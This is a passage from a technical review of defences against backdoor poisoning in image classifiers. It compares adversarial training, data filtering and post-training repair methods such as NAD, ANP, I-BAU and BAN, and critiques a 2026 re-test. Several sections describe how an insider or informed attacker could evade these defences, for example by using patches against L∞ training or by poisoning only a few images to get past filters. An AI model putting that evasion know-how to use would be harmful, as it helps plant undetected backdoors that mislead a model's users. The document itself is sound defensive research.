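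The 2023 journal version by Gao and colleagues reports the same pattern on ten ImageNet classes, with some limits. Defending against a trigger made of faint sinusoidal stripes required an L∞ budget of 12/255, which reduced clean accuracy to about 78%. When they raised the blend strength to 20%, a budget of 8/255 only partly suppressed the backdoor. Spatial training with a larger budget handled most dirty-label patches, but not when the attacker poisoned 10% of the data.

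### Whether random noise would do

Adding random noise takes far less computation than finding the worst perturbation. Gao and colleagues therefore trained other networks on randomly perturbed images and compared them with adversarially trained networks of similar accuracy.

| Trigger | Training | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Ordinary | 94.82% | 100.00% |
| Patch | Random spatial changes | 83.68% | 44.98% |
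| Patch | Adversarial spatial changes | 84.21% | 3.03% |
| Blended picture | Ordinary | 94.50% | 98.47% |
| Blended picture | Random noise | 86.92% | 56.86% |
| Blended picture | Adversarial L∞ changes | 87.17% | 4.56% |

So the search for the worst case matters. In the journal version, which uses a different kind of noise, the blended-picture trigger succeeded 30.96% of the time with random noise and less than 5% with adversarial training, both at an accuracy of about 87%. Stronger noise suppresses backdoors further but lowers accuracy more. Random spatial changes strong enough to cut the patch trigger's success rate to 9.89% also reduced accuracy to 80.49%.

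The patch's 100% success rate with ordinary training is surprisingly high for a clean-label attack. Weng and colleagues reached only 15.2% with twice as much poison. The patch experiment may have used false labels, or the checkerboard may be easier to learn.

### How much the studies really disagree

In *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2024) tested standard adversarial training, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, against seven attacks. They poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images in most cases. Three attacks that used fixed patches still succeeded at least 99.9% of the time, while one that blended a picture into the images succeeded 3.4% of the time and WaNet, which warps the images, succeeded 3.6% of the time.

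At this budget, all three groups found that L∞ training fails against patches, and two found that it works against faint changes to the whole image. Weng and colleagues drew a general conclusion from experiments that mostly used patches. They also measured the change from ordinary training, under which their clean-label attack was weak and could improve a lot. The dirty-label attacks in the other two studies already succeeded nearly 100% of the time under ordinary training, so they could hardly improve.

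Weng and colleagues also tried a watermark on CIFAR-10, and adversarial training raised its success rate from 84.2% to 90.9%. This doesn't fit neatly with the other two studies, where L∞ training suppressed blended pictures, which sound much like watermarks. The most likely explanation is that the watermark was stronger than the 10% blends in those studies, since Gao and colleagues found that stronger blends are harder to suppress.

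The strength of the trigger probably also explains why, with the same budget on MNIST, Manoj and Blum's faint X succeeded at most 6% of the time and the patch 67.2%. The X was kept inside the perturbation set, a limit that did not apply to the patch. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), a thesis that includes the experiment with the X, also reports that with target class 0, the network's error on attacked test images was 9% without poison and 10% when a fifth of the data was poisoned. The poison therefore did little to weaken the network's resistance to ordinary adversarial examples, which the training was originally meant to provide.

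Zhao and Wressnegger found that adversarial training suppressed backdoors better when the poisoning rate was lower, even for patches. This is encouraging for defenders if an insider can alter only a few images. But a low poisoning rate doesn't guarantee that the defence will work, because 250 clean-label images were enough to defeat L∞ training at 12/255 in the experiment by Gao and colleagues.

### Composite adversarial training

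A defender usually doesn't know whether to expect a patch or a blend. Gao and colleagues therefore combined the two perturbations that had worked best and called the method composite adversarial training. For each training image, the algorithm searches for a harmful spatial distortion and a harmful L∞ change, then trains the network on the result. The budgets were small, 0.025 for the distortion and 2/255 for the L∞ change.

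They tested this on CIFAR-10 against seven triggers, this time using false labels for the ordinary patches. The average attack success rate fell from 97.24% to 2.44%, and no trigger succeeded more than 5.5% of the time, but average clean accuracy also fell, from 94.41% to 81.60%. Both perturbations were needed, because L∞ training alone didn't stop the patches and spatial training alone didn't stop the blends.

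CIFAR-100 was harder. The average attack success rate fell from 97.85% to 5.46%, but a blended random pattern still succeeded 22.88% of the time. Accuracy on clean images dropped from 75.89% to 56.18%.

The journal version uses larger budgets and mixes in some random noise to recover accuracy. In separate tests, replacing 10% of the adversarial perturbation with noise raised clean accuracy by one or two percentage points without restoring the backdoor, but replacing 40% usually made the defence ineffective. With 20% noise, the composite method kept every trigger on CIFAR-10 below 10% except the sinusoidal stripes. It also failed to suppress patches completely at poisoning rates of 5% or 10%.

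### An attacker who knows about the defence

Gao and colleagues also simulated an attacker who expects adversarial training. The attacker adversarially trains a surrogate network and uses it to optimise small changes to 1% of the training images, so that the victim's network will respond to a patch that appears only at the time of the attack, as in *Sleeper Agent*. Against a victim using L∞ adversarial training at 8/255, the attack succeeded less than 3% of the time, however large the changes to the training images.

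This is weak evidence that the defence can withstand an informed attacker. The attack did poorly even on ordinarily trained networks, succeeding 1.7% of the time with the smallest changes and 48.7% with the largest. It was also needlessly complicated, because an attacker who knows that a team uses L∞ training at 8/255 can put a visible patch on the training images and expect it to work almost every time.

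Gao and colleagues ran this test only against L∞ training, so it doesn't show how well composite training would hold up. An informed attacker might choose a large patch in a single colour, a stronger blend or the sinusoidal stripes. An insider who helps to set up the training could more simply argue for the standard L∞ version on grounds of cost and then use a patch.

### Filtering the data first

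Zhao and Wressnegger's own defence exploits the fact that patches resist adversarial perturbations. It has three stages:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on all the data for 20 rounds.
2. Attack every training image with a small budget of 2/255, and discard the images whose predicted label holds up. These should include most of the images with patches.
3. Train a new network adversarially on the remaining images, with a budget of 8/255, to suppress the fainter triggers that the filter missed.

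The second stage is similar to the method of Yin and colleagues, who counted the steps needed to change each image's label, but this filter doesn't have to catch every kind of trigger. The table gives the attack success rates on CIFAR-10 for each part of the defence and for both together, with the average for the filter alone added. Two of the attacks generate a different trigger for each image. The triggers are visible in one attack and faint in the other.

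| Trigger | Adversarial training alone | Filter, then ordinary training | Filter, then adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 100.0% | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Trojan patch | 100.0% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Clean-label patch | 100.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Visible, different for each image | 99.8% | 99.9% | 6.9% |
| Faint, different for each image | 7.6% | 100.0% | 4.9% |
| Blended picture | 3.4% | 100.0% | 2.6% |
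| Warp | 3.6% | 98.6% | 3.3% |
| **Average** | 59% | 58% | 3% |

The filter provides nearly all the protection against the patches, while adversarial training provides nearly all of it against the blend, the warp and the faint trigger. Each part fails on its own against the visible trigger that differs between images, but the combination works. The filter left about 130 of the 5,000 poisoned images in the data. These were enough to give an ordinarily trained network a backdoor with a success rate of 99.9%, but with adversarial training the rate was 6.9%.

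The combination also worked on German traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet, reducing average attack success rates to 1.3% and 1.8%. On CIFAR-10, it remained effective at poisoning rates of 1% and 5%. At 20%, WaNet's warp succeeded 14.3% of the time and clean accuracy dropped to 72.2%.

An attacker who knew about this defence would look for a trigger that still works after adversarial training, but that a small perturbation can disrupt in an ordinary network, so that the filter keeps the poisoned images. The seven attacks weren't designed to do this, so their failure doesn't rule out such a trigger.

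### Triggers that survive

Later work has found triggers that largely survive adversarial training. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested one such trigger on three network designs. Adversarial training reduced its success rate from 98% to 90% on the first, from 90% to 86% on the second and from 81% to 64% on the third.

In a semantic backdoor, the trigger is the subject of the picture rather than an added pattern. The attacker takes images of something outside the classifier's classes and adds them to the training data under the target label. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) describes collections of such networks, some adversarially trained with budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. The attack success rate was close to the networks' ordinary accuracy, while untampered networks assigned the same images to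 the target class about as often as chance. There was little reason to expect adversarial training to prevent the attack, because a small change to the pixels doesn't turn one kind of object into another, and no other training images contradict the false label.

Part of the problem may be that adversarial training usually searches for any change that makes the network wrong, without aiming for a particular class. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* reports that when this kind of search misled backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, the wrong answers did not favour the backdoor's target class. If the same is true during training, the network gets little training against the backdoor itself. The finding also means that a team can't confirm a backdoor is gone by running an ordinary adversarial attack and checking whether one class comes up unusually often. Searches aimed at a suspected target class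 often reached it, but the changes they found may have had nothing to do with the backdoor.

Networks trained on clean data can also have weaknesses that work like backdoors. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched published networks for a fixed trigger that sends most images to one class. In an ordinary ImageNet network, they found a patch that covered 0.9% of the image and worked 93.8% of the time. An insider who can read the weights could use such a patch without poisoning any training data.

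They then searched five ImageNet networks adversarially trained with different L2 budgets. At the smaller budgets, they kept finding patches that worked more than 70% of the time. At the largest budget, 5.0, a working patch had to be bigger than the planted triggers they used for comparison, so they no longer counted it as a backdoor. However, that network's clean accuracy was 56.13%, compared with 75.80% for an ordinary network.

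A larger adversarial training budget didn't always help. Triggers that transform the image's features instead of adding a patch succeeded 20% of the time at a budget of 1.0 but 60% of the time at 3.0. Tao and colleagues conclude that adversarial training gives some protection against natural backdoors but considerably reduces accuracy.

### What the loss of accuracy means for a user

On CIFAR-10, composite training more than tripled the error rate on clean images, from 5.6% to 18.4%. If it also reduced the error rate on triggered images from about 97% to 20%, it would lower the total number of errors only when more than about one image in seven had the trigger. In practice, triggered images would probably be far rarer than that.

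Counting errors understates the value of the defence, though, because an attacker can choose when to use the trigger. One misread stop sign at a busy junction could do more harm than many misread signs elsewhere. But ordinary errors can be dangerous too, and adversarial training can cause more of them. In Zhao and Wressnegger's experiments on German traffic signs, adversarial training on the filtered data gave 88% accuracy on clean signs, compared with about 96% for ordinary training on the same data, so a car would misread about 120 clean signs in every 1,000 instead of 40.

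A team that already needs adversarial training to resist adversarial examples has accepted most of the loss in accuracy. Its main concern should be that the standard L∞ version leaves it exposed to patches. Adding the filter lowered average accuracy on the poisoned CIFAR-10 datasets only from 83.4% to 82.9%, and lowered accuracy on clean traffic sign data by about two percentage points.

A team that cares only about backdoors may do better with a method that avoids adversarial training. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) describes one called HARVEY, which trains a network to be as backdoored as possible. It starts with the half of the training images that an ordinary network fits best, since poisoned images tend to be easy to learn. It then trains a second network on those images while making it unlearn the rest, and repeats this with images that are increasingly likely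 to be poisoned. The second network eventually recognises the poisoned images and little else. The defender discards the images this network recognises, recovers clean ones discarded by mistake, and trains an ordinary network on what remains.

Zhao and Wressnegger report that HARVEY kept the attack success rate below 2% in the worst case, with negligible loss of accuracy and without trusted clean images. However, they used a poisoning rate of 10% for most attacks, and the method depends on poisoned images being easier to learn than clean ones. In their 2024 experiments with BadNets, that difference was clear at a poisoning rate of 10% but disappeared at 1%. An insider who poisons only a few dozen images might therefore evade this kind of filter.

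## Controlled experiments: adversarial repair of a trained model

If a filter misses those few dozen images, or an insider edits the weights after training, the team ends up with a backdoored model, which it can try to repair instead of training a new one. Repair starts from the finished weights, so it can be used however the backdoor got there. Composite adversarial training and the filters, by contrast, need the full training set and an honest training run.

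The defender usually needs a set of trusted images, often about 5% of the size of the training set. For CIFAR-10 that means 2,500 images, too few to train a good network from scratch. Someone other than the suspected insider should collect them, because a few images that contain the trigger and have false labels could restore the backdoor.

### Retraining on clean images

The simplest repair is fine-tuning, or training the model further, here on clean images. Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, tried it on three network designs and four triggers, using CIFAR-10 and 4,242 photographs of flowers in five classes. They replaced 10% of the target class with falsely labelled images containing the trigger, trained the networks, and then fine-tuned them on a clean set a quarter the size of the poisoned one. The attack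 success rate fell from an average of 57% to 6% on CIFAR-10, and from 34% to 8% on the flowers. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

One backdoor partly survived in a NasNet, where a black square still worked on 18% of the flower photographs. That network misclassified about 13% of clean flowers, so if its errors fell evenly across the four wrong classes, only about 3% of clean flowers would land in the target class. Truong and colleagues also found that retraining sometimes failed against strong triggers covering the whole image.

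Their clean set was large, at 19% of all the data, and fine-tuning works less well with less clean data. With 5%, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) found in *Neural Attention Distillation* that it cut the average success rate of six attacks only from 99% to 37%. With 500 images, Wu and Wang (2021) found in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* that a backdoor triggered by a blended picture still succeeded 47% of the time. Doubling the size of the training steps reduced this to 10%, but also doubled the average loss of accuracy across their attacks, to seven percentage points. Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022) found in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* that a BadNets patch still succeeded 99.3% of the time on Tiny ImageNet after fine-tuning.

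The likely reason, according to *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), is that clean images don't activate the backdoor. The model already classifies them correctly, so training on them does little to change the weights that respond to the trigger.

Li and colleagues' own method, neural attention distillation (NAD), adds some pressure. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored model, which becomes the teacher, and then trains the original model, the student, to minimise

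classification loss + β × Σ ‖ A_T/‖A_T‖ − A_S/‖A_S‖ ‖

A_T and A_S are the teacher's and student's attention maps, which record how strongly each part of the image activates a layer. The sum runs over several layers, and β sets how closely the student must match the teacher. With 5% clean data, NAD reduced the attacks' average success rate to 7% and lowered accuracy from 83.5% to 80.8%. However, Li and colleagues chose a different β for each attack, and a defender can't do this without knowing the attack.

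### Progressive backdoor erasing

The most useful images for repair would be ones that contain the trigger and carry their correct labels, but the defender doesn't know the trigger. Mu and colleagues proposed using adversarial examples instead. When they searched for small changes that would make a clean CIFAR-10 network give any wrong answer, the wrong answers were spread evenly over the classes, about 11% in each. Backdoored networks classified more than 40% of the altered images as the target class.

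The features of these images also resembled those of triggered images. For WaNet's warp, the average distance between the two sets of features was 15.9, compared with 48.1 when the adversarial examples came from a clean network. Mu and colleagues suggest that activating the backdoor's neurons is an easy way to change the network's answer, so the search for adversarial examples tends to activate them. They also proved that, for a simple linear classifier, the adversarial change points partly in the direction of the trigger.

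Their method, progressive backdoor erasing, repeats three steps:

1. Compute adversarial examples for a set of images and fine-tune the model on them with the original labels.
2. Fine-tune on the unaltered images to recover accuracy.
3. Compare the outputs of the original and repaired models on every training image. Keep the images on which they agree most, since these are probably clean, and use them in the next round.

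A defender with trusted images needs to run only the first two steps, and only once. In this setting, the success rates of five attacks on CIFAR-10 fell from about 99% or more to at most 1.4%, and accuracy fell by at most 1.6 points. Composite adversarial training lowered accuracy by about 13 points on the same dataset.

Without trusted images, the method starts from a random sample of the poisoned training data. It still reduced the success rate of four of the attacks to below 2%, but the BadNets patch succeeded 11.3% of the time. Mu and colleagues explain that the third step misses some poisoned images, and that only a few are enough for a visible patch to work. On German traffic signs, accuracy also dropped from about 99% to 90% or 91% for four of the five attacks.

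Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024) extended the method in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* so that it needs only a small set of images, which may include some poisoned ones, instead of the original training data. They added a second filter and a teacher network, and trained the model to unlearn the poisoned images they found.

The observation behind both methods doesn't always hold. It failed for the networks in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, where only 1% of the images were classified as the target class for WaNet. Those networks had a clean accuracy of about 79%, against 94% in Mu and colleagues' experiments, and WaNet's warp worked only 60% of the time. Weak backdoors can't be the whole explanation, because the patch worked 97% of the time. The search settings may also matter. Mu and colleagues adjusted theirs to each attack, which again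 assumes knowledge the defender doesn't have.

### Adversarial unlearning

A trigger such as a patch has to work on many different images. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, therefore changed the adversarial training formula so that the opponent must choose one change for all n trusted images:

minimise over θ: max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C of (1/n) Σ L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ)

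The budget can be much larger when a single change has to fit every image. Zeng and colleagues set the budget, C, to an L2 distance of 10, which easily covers a 3 × 3 patch (at most about 5.2) if pixel values run from 0 to 1. In ordinary adversarial training, an opponent with that budget could thoroughly disguise each image. A shared change does much less damage, and they found that a large budget had no noticeable effect on clean accuracy.

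Simply alternating between finding the worst change and updating the weights gave erratic results over 20 runs. Their algorithm, I-BAU, also estimates how the worst change would shift as the weights change, and uses that estimate in each update. With 5,000 clean images, it reduced the success rates of seven attacks on CIFAR-10 from at least 98% to between 3% and 18%, where guessing would give about 10%. Accuracy fell by at most 2.5 points. With only 100 clean images, the success rate of one watermark trigger fell from nearly 100% to 4%, but accuracy dropped from 84.9% to 76.9%.

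The assumption of a single shared change is weaker for triggers that differ from image to image. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, found that I-BAU left one such attack at 63% on CIFAR-10. They went back to a separate change for each image, but concentrated on changes that fool the backdoored model and the model under repair into giving the same wrong answer. If a trigger still works after the repair, it must do exactly this. For each trusted image, the algorithm finds such a change and then updates the model to minimise

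L(θ, x, y) − log(1 − p_wrong)

The first term preserves accuracy on the clean image x. In the second, p_wrong is the probability that the model under repair repeats the backdoored model's wrong answer on the altered image. The algorithm drops this term if the backdoored model answers correctly.

On CIFAR-10, this left the attack success rate at 1.5% for a patch and 6.1% for a blended picture, and accuracy fell by about two points in each case. The repair failed against WaNet on Tiny ImageNet. The search could change each pixel value by at most 0.2, and the largest change made by WaNet's warp averaged 0.348 on that dataset. On CIFAR-10, where the repair worked against WaNet, the average was 0.172. This fits the distance argument, but a white patch can also change dark pixels by far more than 0.2, and the method removed the patch backdoor on both datasets.

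The second term also allows a different wrong answer, so an attacker who can no longer choose the label can still cause errors. On Tiny ImageNet, the repaired model assigned only 0.06% of images containing the blended picture to the target class, but it labelled just 25% of them correctly, compared with 50% of clean images.

### Repairing the neurons

Wu and Wang looked for the backdoor by changing the network instead of the image. They multiplied each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias (a constant added to its input) by 1 + ξ, choosing small values of δ and ξ to cause the most errors on clean images. Backdoored networks failed under smaller changes than a clean one did, and most of their errors went to the target class even without the trigger. A neuron involved in the backdoor barely activates on clean images, but strengthening its inputs can activate it.

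Their method, adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), gives each neuron a mask value m between 0 and 1 and solves

minimise over m: α L(m·w, b) + (1 − α) max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ)·w, (1 + ξ)·b)

Here w and b are the weights and biases, and α balances accuracy against resistance to the changes. The defender then switches off the weights of every neuron whose mask value falls below a threshold. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons to mask, so a few images can be enough. With 500 images, ANP reduced the average success rate of six attacks from 98% to 1.2% and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points.

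BAN uses the same kind of change but keeps the neurons. It fine-tunes the network to minimise

L(w, b) + λ L((1 + δ)·w, (1 + ξ)·b)

The second term activates the backdoor on clean images and trains the network to label them correctly anyway. This addresses the weakness that Xu and colleagues see in ordinary fine-tuning.

### Different results for the same repair

Researchers have obtained very different results with the same methods. The table shows how often a blended picture still worked on CIFAR-10 after repair.

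| Repair | Study that introduced it | Mu and colleagues | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 4.0% | 1.6% | 97.7% |
| ANP | 0.5% | 1.8% | 84.9% |
| I-BAU | 13.0% | not tested | 14.0% |

Wei and colleagues gave NAD and ANP at least as much clean data as their inventors had used, so a shortage of images doesn't explain why those two failed. The settings may have contributed, since Wei and colleagues used those recommended by BackdoorBench, while Li and colleagues tuned NAD to each attack. Small differences in the trigger or network may also matter. Wei and colleagues were promoting a rival method and had little reason to tune the others, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger would struggle to tune them to the attack.

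Default settings can also greatly reduce accuracy. When Zeng and colleagues applied NAD to German traffic signs, accuracy fell from about 98% to between 10% and 48%. They attribute the drop to NAD flipping images at random, which is harmless for photographs of cats but can change the meaning of a road sign.

### The 2026 re-test

In March 2026, Abad and three co-authors re-tested BAN and NAD in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*. Two of the four had also worked on BAN, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad. After each repair of a CIFAR-10 network, the team tested the original trigger and then searched for other image changes that would produce the target label.

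| Trigger | Original trigger after BAN | Other changes after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Other changes after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Warp | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Blended picture | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Different for each image | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

A clean network gives the target label to about 10% of images with the trigger, so both repairs almost completely disabled the original triggers. The exception was the trigger that differs between images, which still produced the target label in 21.1% of cases after repair with BAN.

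The re-test gave NAD an advantage that most defenders lack, because its teacher was a separate network trained on the full clean dataset. Anyone who had such a teacher could use it in place of the backdoored model.

Abad and co-authors conclude that repair blocks the original trigger's route into the backdoor's region of feature space but leaves the region in place. To support this, they measured the average shift that a patch trigger causes in an unrepaired network's features, then applied that shift directly to the features of 100 clean images. The average probability of the target class rose from 7% to about 90% after 60% of the shift, and to nearly 100% after all of it. They search for changes to the image that both raise the target class's score and move the features in this direction.

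### Whether the region really survives

The results might be much the same even if no backdoor were left. Small changes computed for each image easily fool an ordinary network, and can usually push it towards a chosen class as well. The main experiments in the re-test allowed changes of 32/255, four times the usual budget. The default in the appendix is 8/255, and the results for repaired networks don't include the budget used. A high success rate at 32/255 would be unsurprising even in a clean network.

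The paper doesn't report the obvious control, which is to run the same search on networks that never had a backdoor. It tests clean networks only with the original triggers, and takes the triggers' failure as confirmation that these networks have no backdoor region. But the original triggers mostly fail on the repaired networks too, so this test can't distinguish a clean network from one with a surviving region.

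The search's success rate on a clean network is missing, and it could reverse the conclusion. If the search reached the target class in 30% of cases on a clean network, the patch's 81% after BAN would be strong evidence that part of the backdoor had survived. If the clean rate were 95%, the repaired network would be harder to manipulate than a clean one.

Another comparison in the paper weakens the claim. Abad and co-authors ran a standard adversarial attack that aims for the target class but ignores the backdoor's direction in feature space. On unrepaired ResNet-18 networks with a budget of 32/255, this attack did at least as well as their guided search in all 12 combinations of dataset and trigger, so knowing the direction did not help in reaching the target class.

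They reply that the guided search shows whether a change uses the backdoor, because it moves the features further in the backdoor's direction. But the search rewards movement in that direction, so we should expect it to find some. The direction may also not be unique to the backdoor. In a clean network, the features of target-class images differ from those of other images, and a shift towards the target-class features should raise the target score in a similar way.

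The changes also differ from an ordinary trigger, such as a sticker on a sign, because an attacker needs access to the weights to compute a new one for each image. Abad and co-authors leave the search for a single change that works on many images to future work. An insider who can still read the repaired weights could attack the model this way, but could probably do the same to a model that never had a backdoor.

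So the claim that a region survives repair is plausible but unproven. The re-test does show that disabling the original trigger doesn't make a model resistant to adversarial examples, and there is no reason to expect BAN or NAD to provide that resistance.

### What to measure before calling a model repaired

If the team knows the trigger, it should measure the attack success rate on images from outside the target class and compare it with the rate for a clean network. It should also vary the trigger's strength and position, since an attacker can use a stronger version than the one in the training images. Even when the success rate is low, the model may still misclassify triggered images, so Wei and colleagues also report the share of these images that receive their true label. After ANP, one attack on Tiny ImageNet had a success rate of 0%, but the model labelled only 12% of the triggered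 images correctly. Its accuracy on clean images had also fallen from 57% to 35%, so the team should check clean accuracy too, preferably for each class.

More often the team doesn't know the trigger. It can then plant several backdoors in copies of a clean model, including a patch, a blend and a warp, and repair them all with the same settings. If the settings work only when adjusted for each trigger, there is little reason to trust them on the unknown one. The team should also run the repair several times, because the simple version of adversarial unlearning was erratic.

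A targeted search like the one in the re-test is useful if the team also runs it, with the same budget, on clean networks of the same design and accuracy. The team should also aim the search at every class in the repaired model, because a leftover backdoor should make one class unusually easy to reach, while a general weakness to adversarial examples should affect many classes. Trigger inversion is a stricter test because it looks for a single small change that works on most images, as a practical trigger must.

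All these checks could miss a backdoor that only a secret key can activate, like the one Goldwasser and colleagues built. If the suspect had access to the training code or weights, and the team still has data it trusts, training a new model with independently checked code is safer than repairing the old one.
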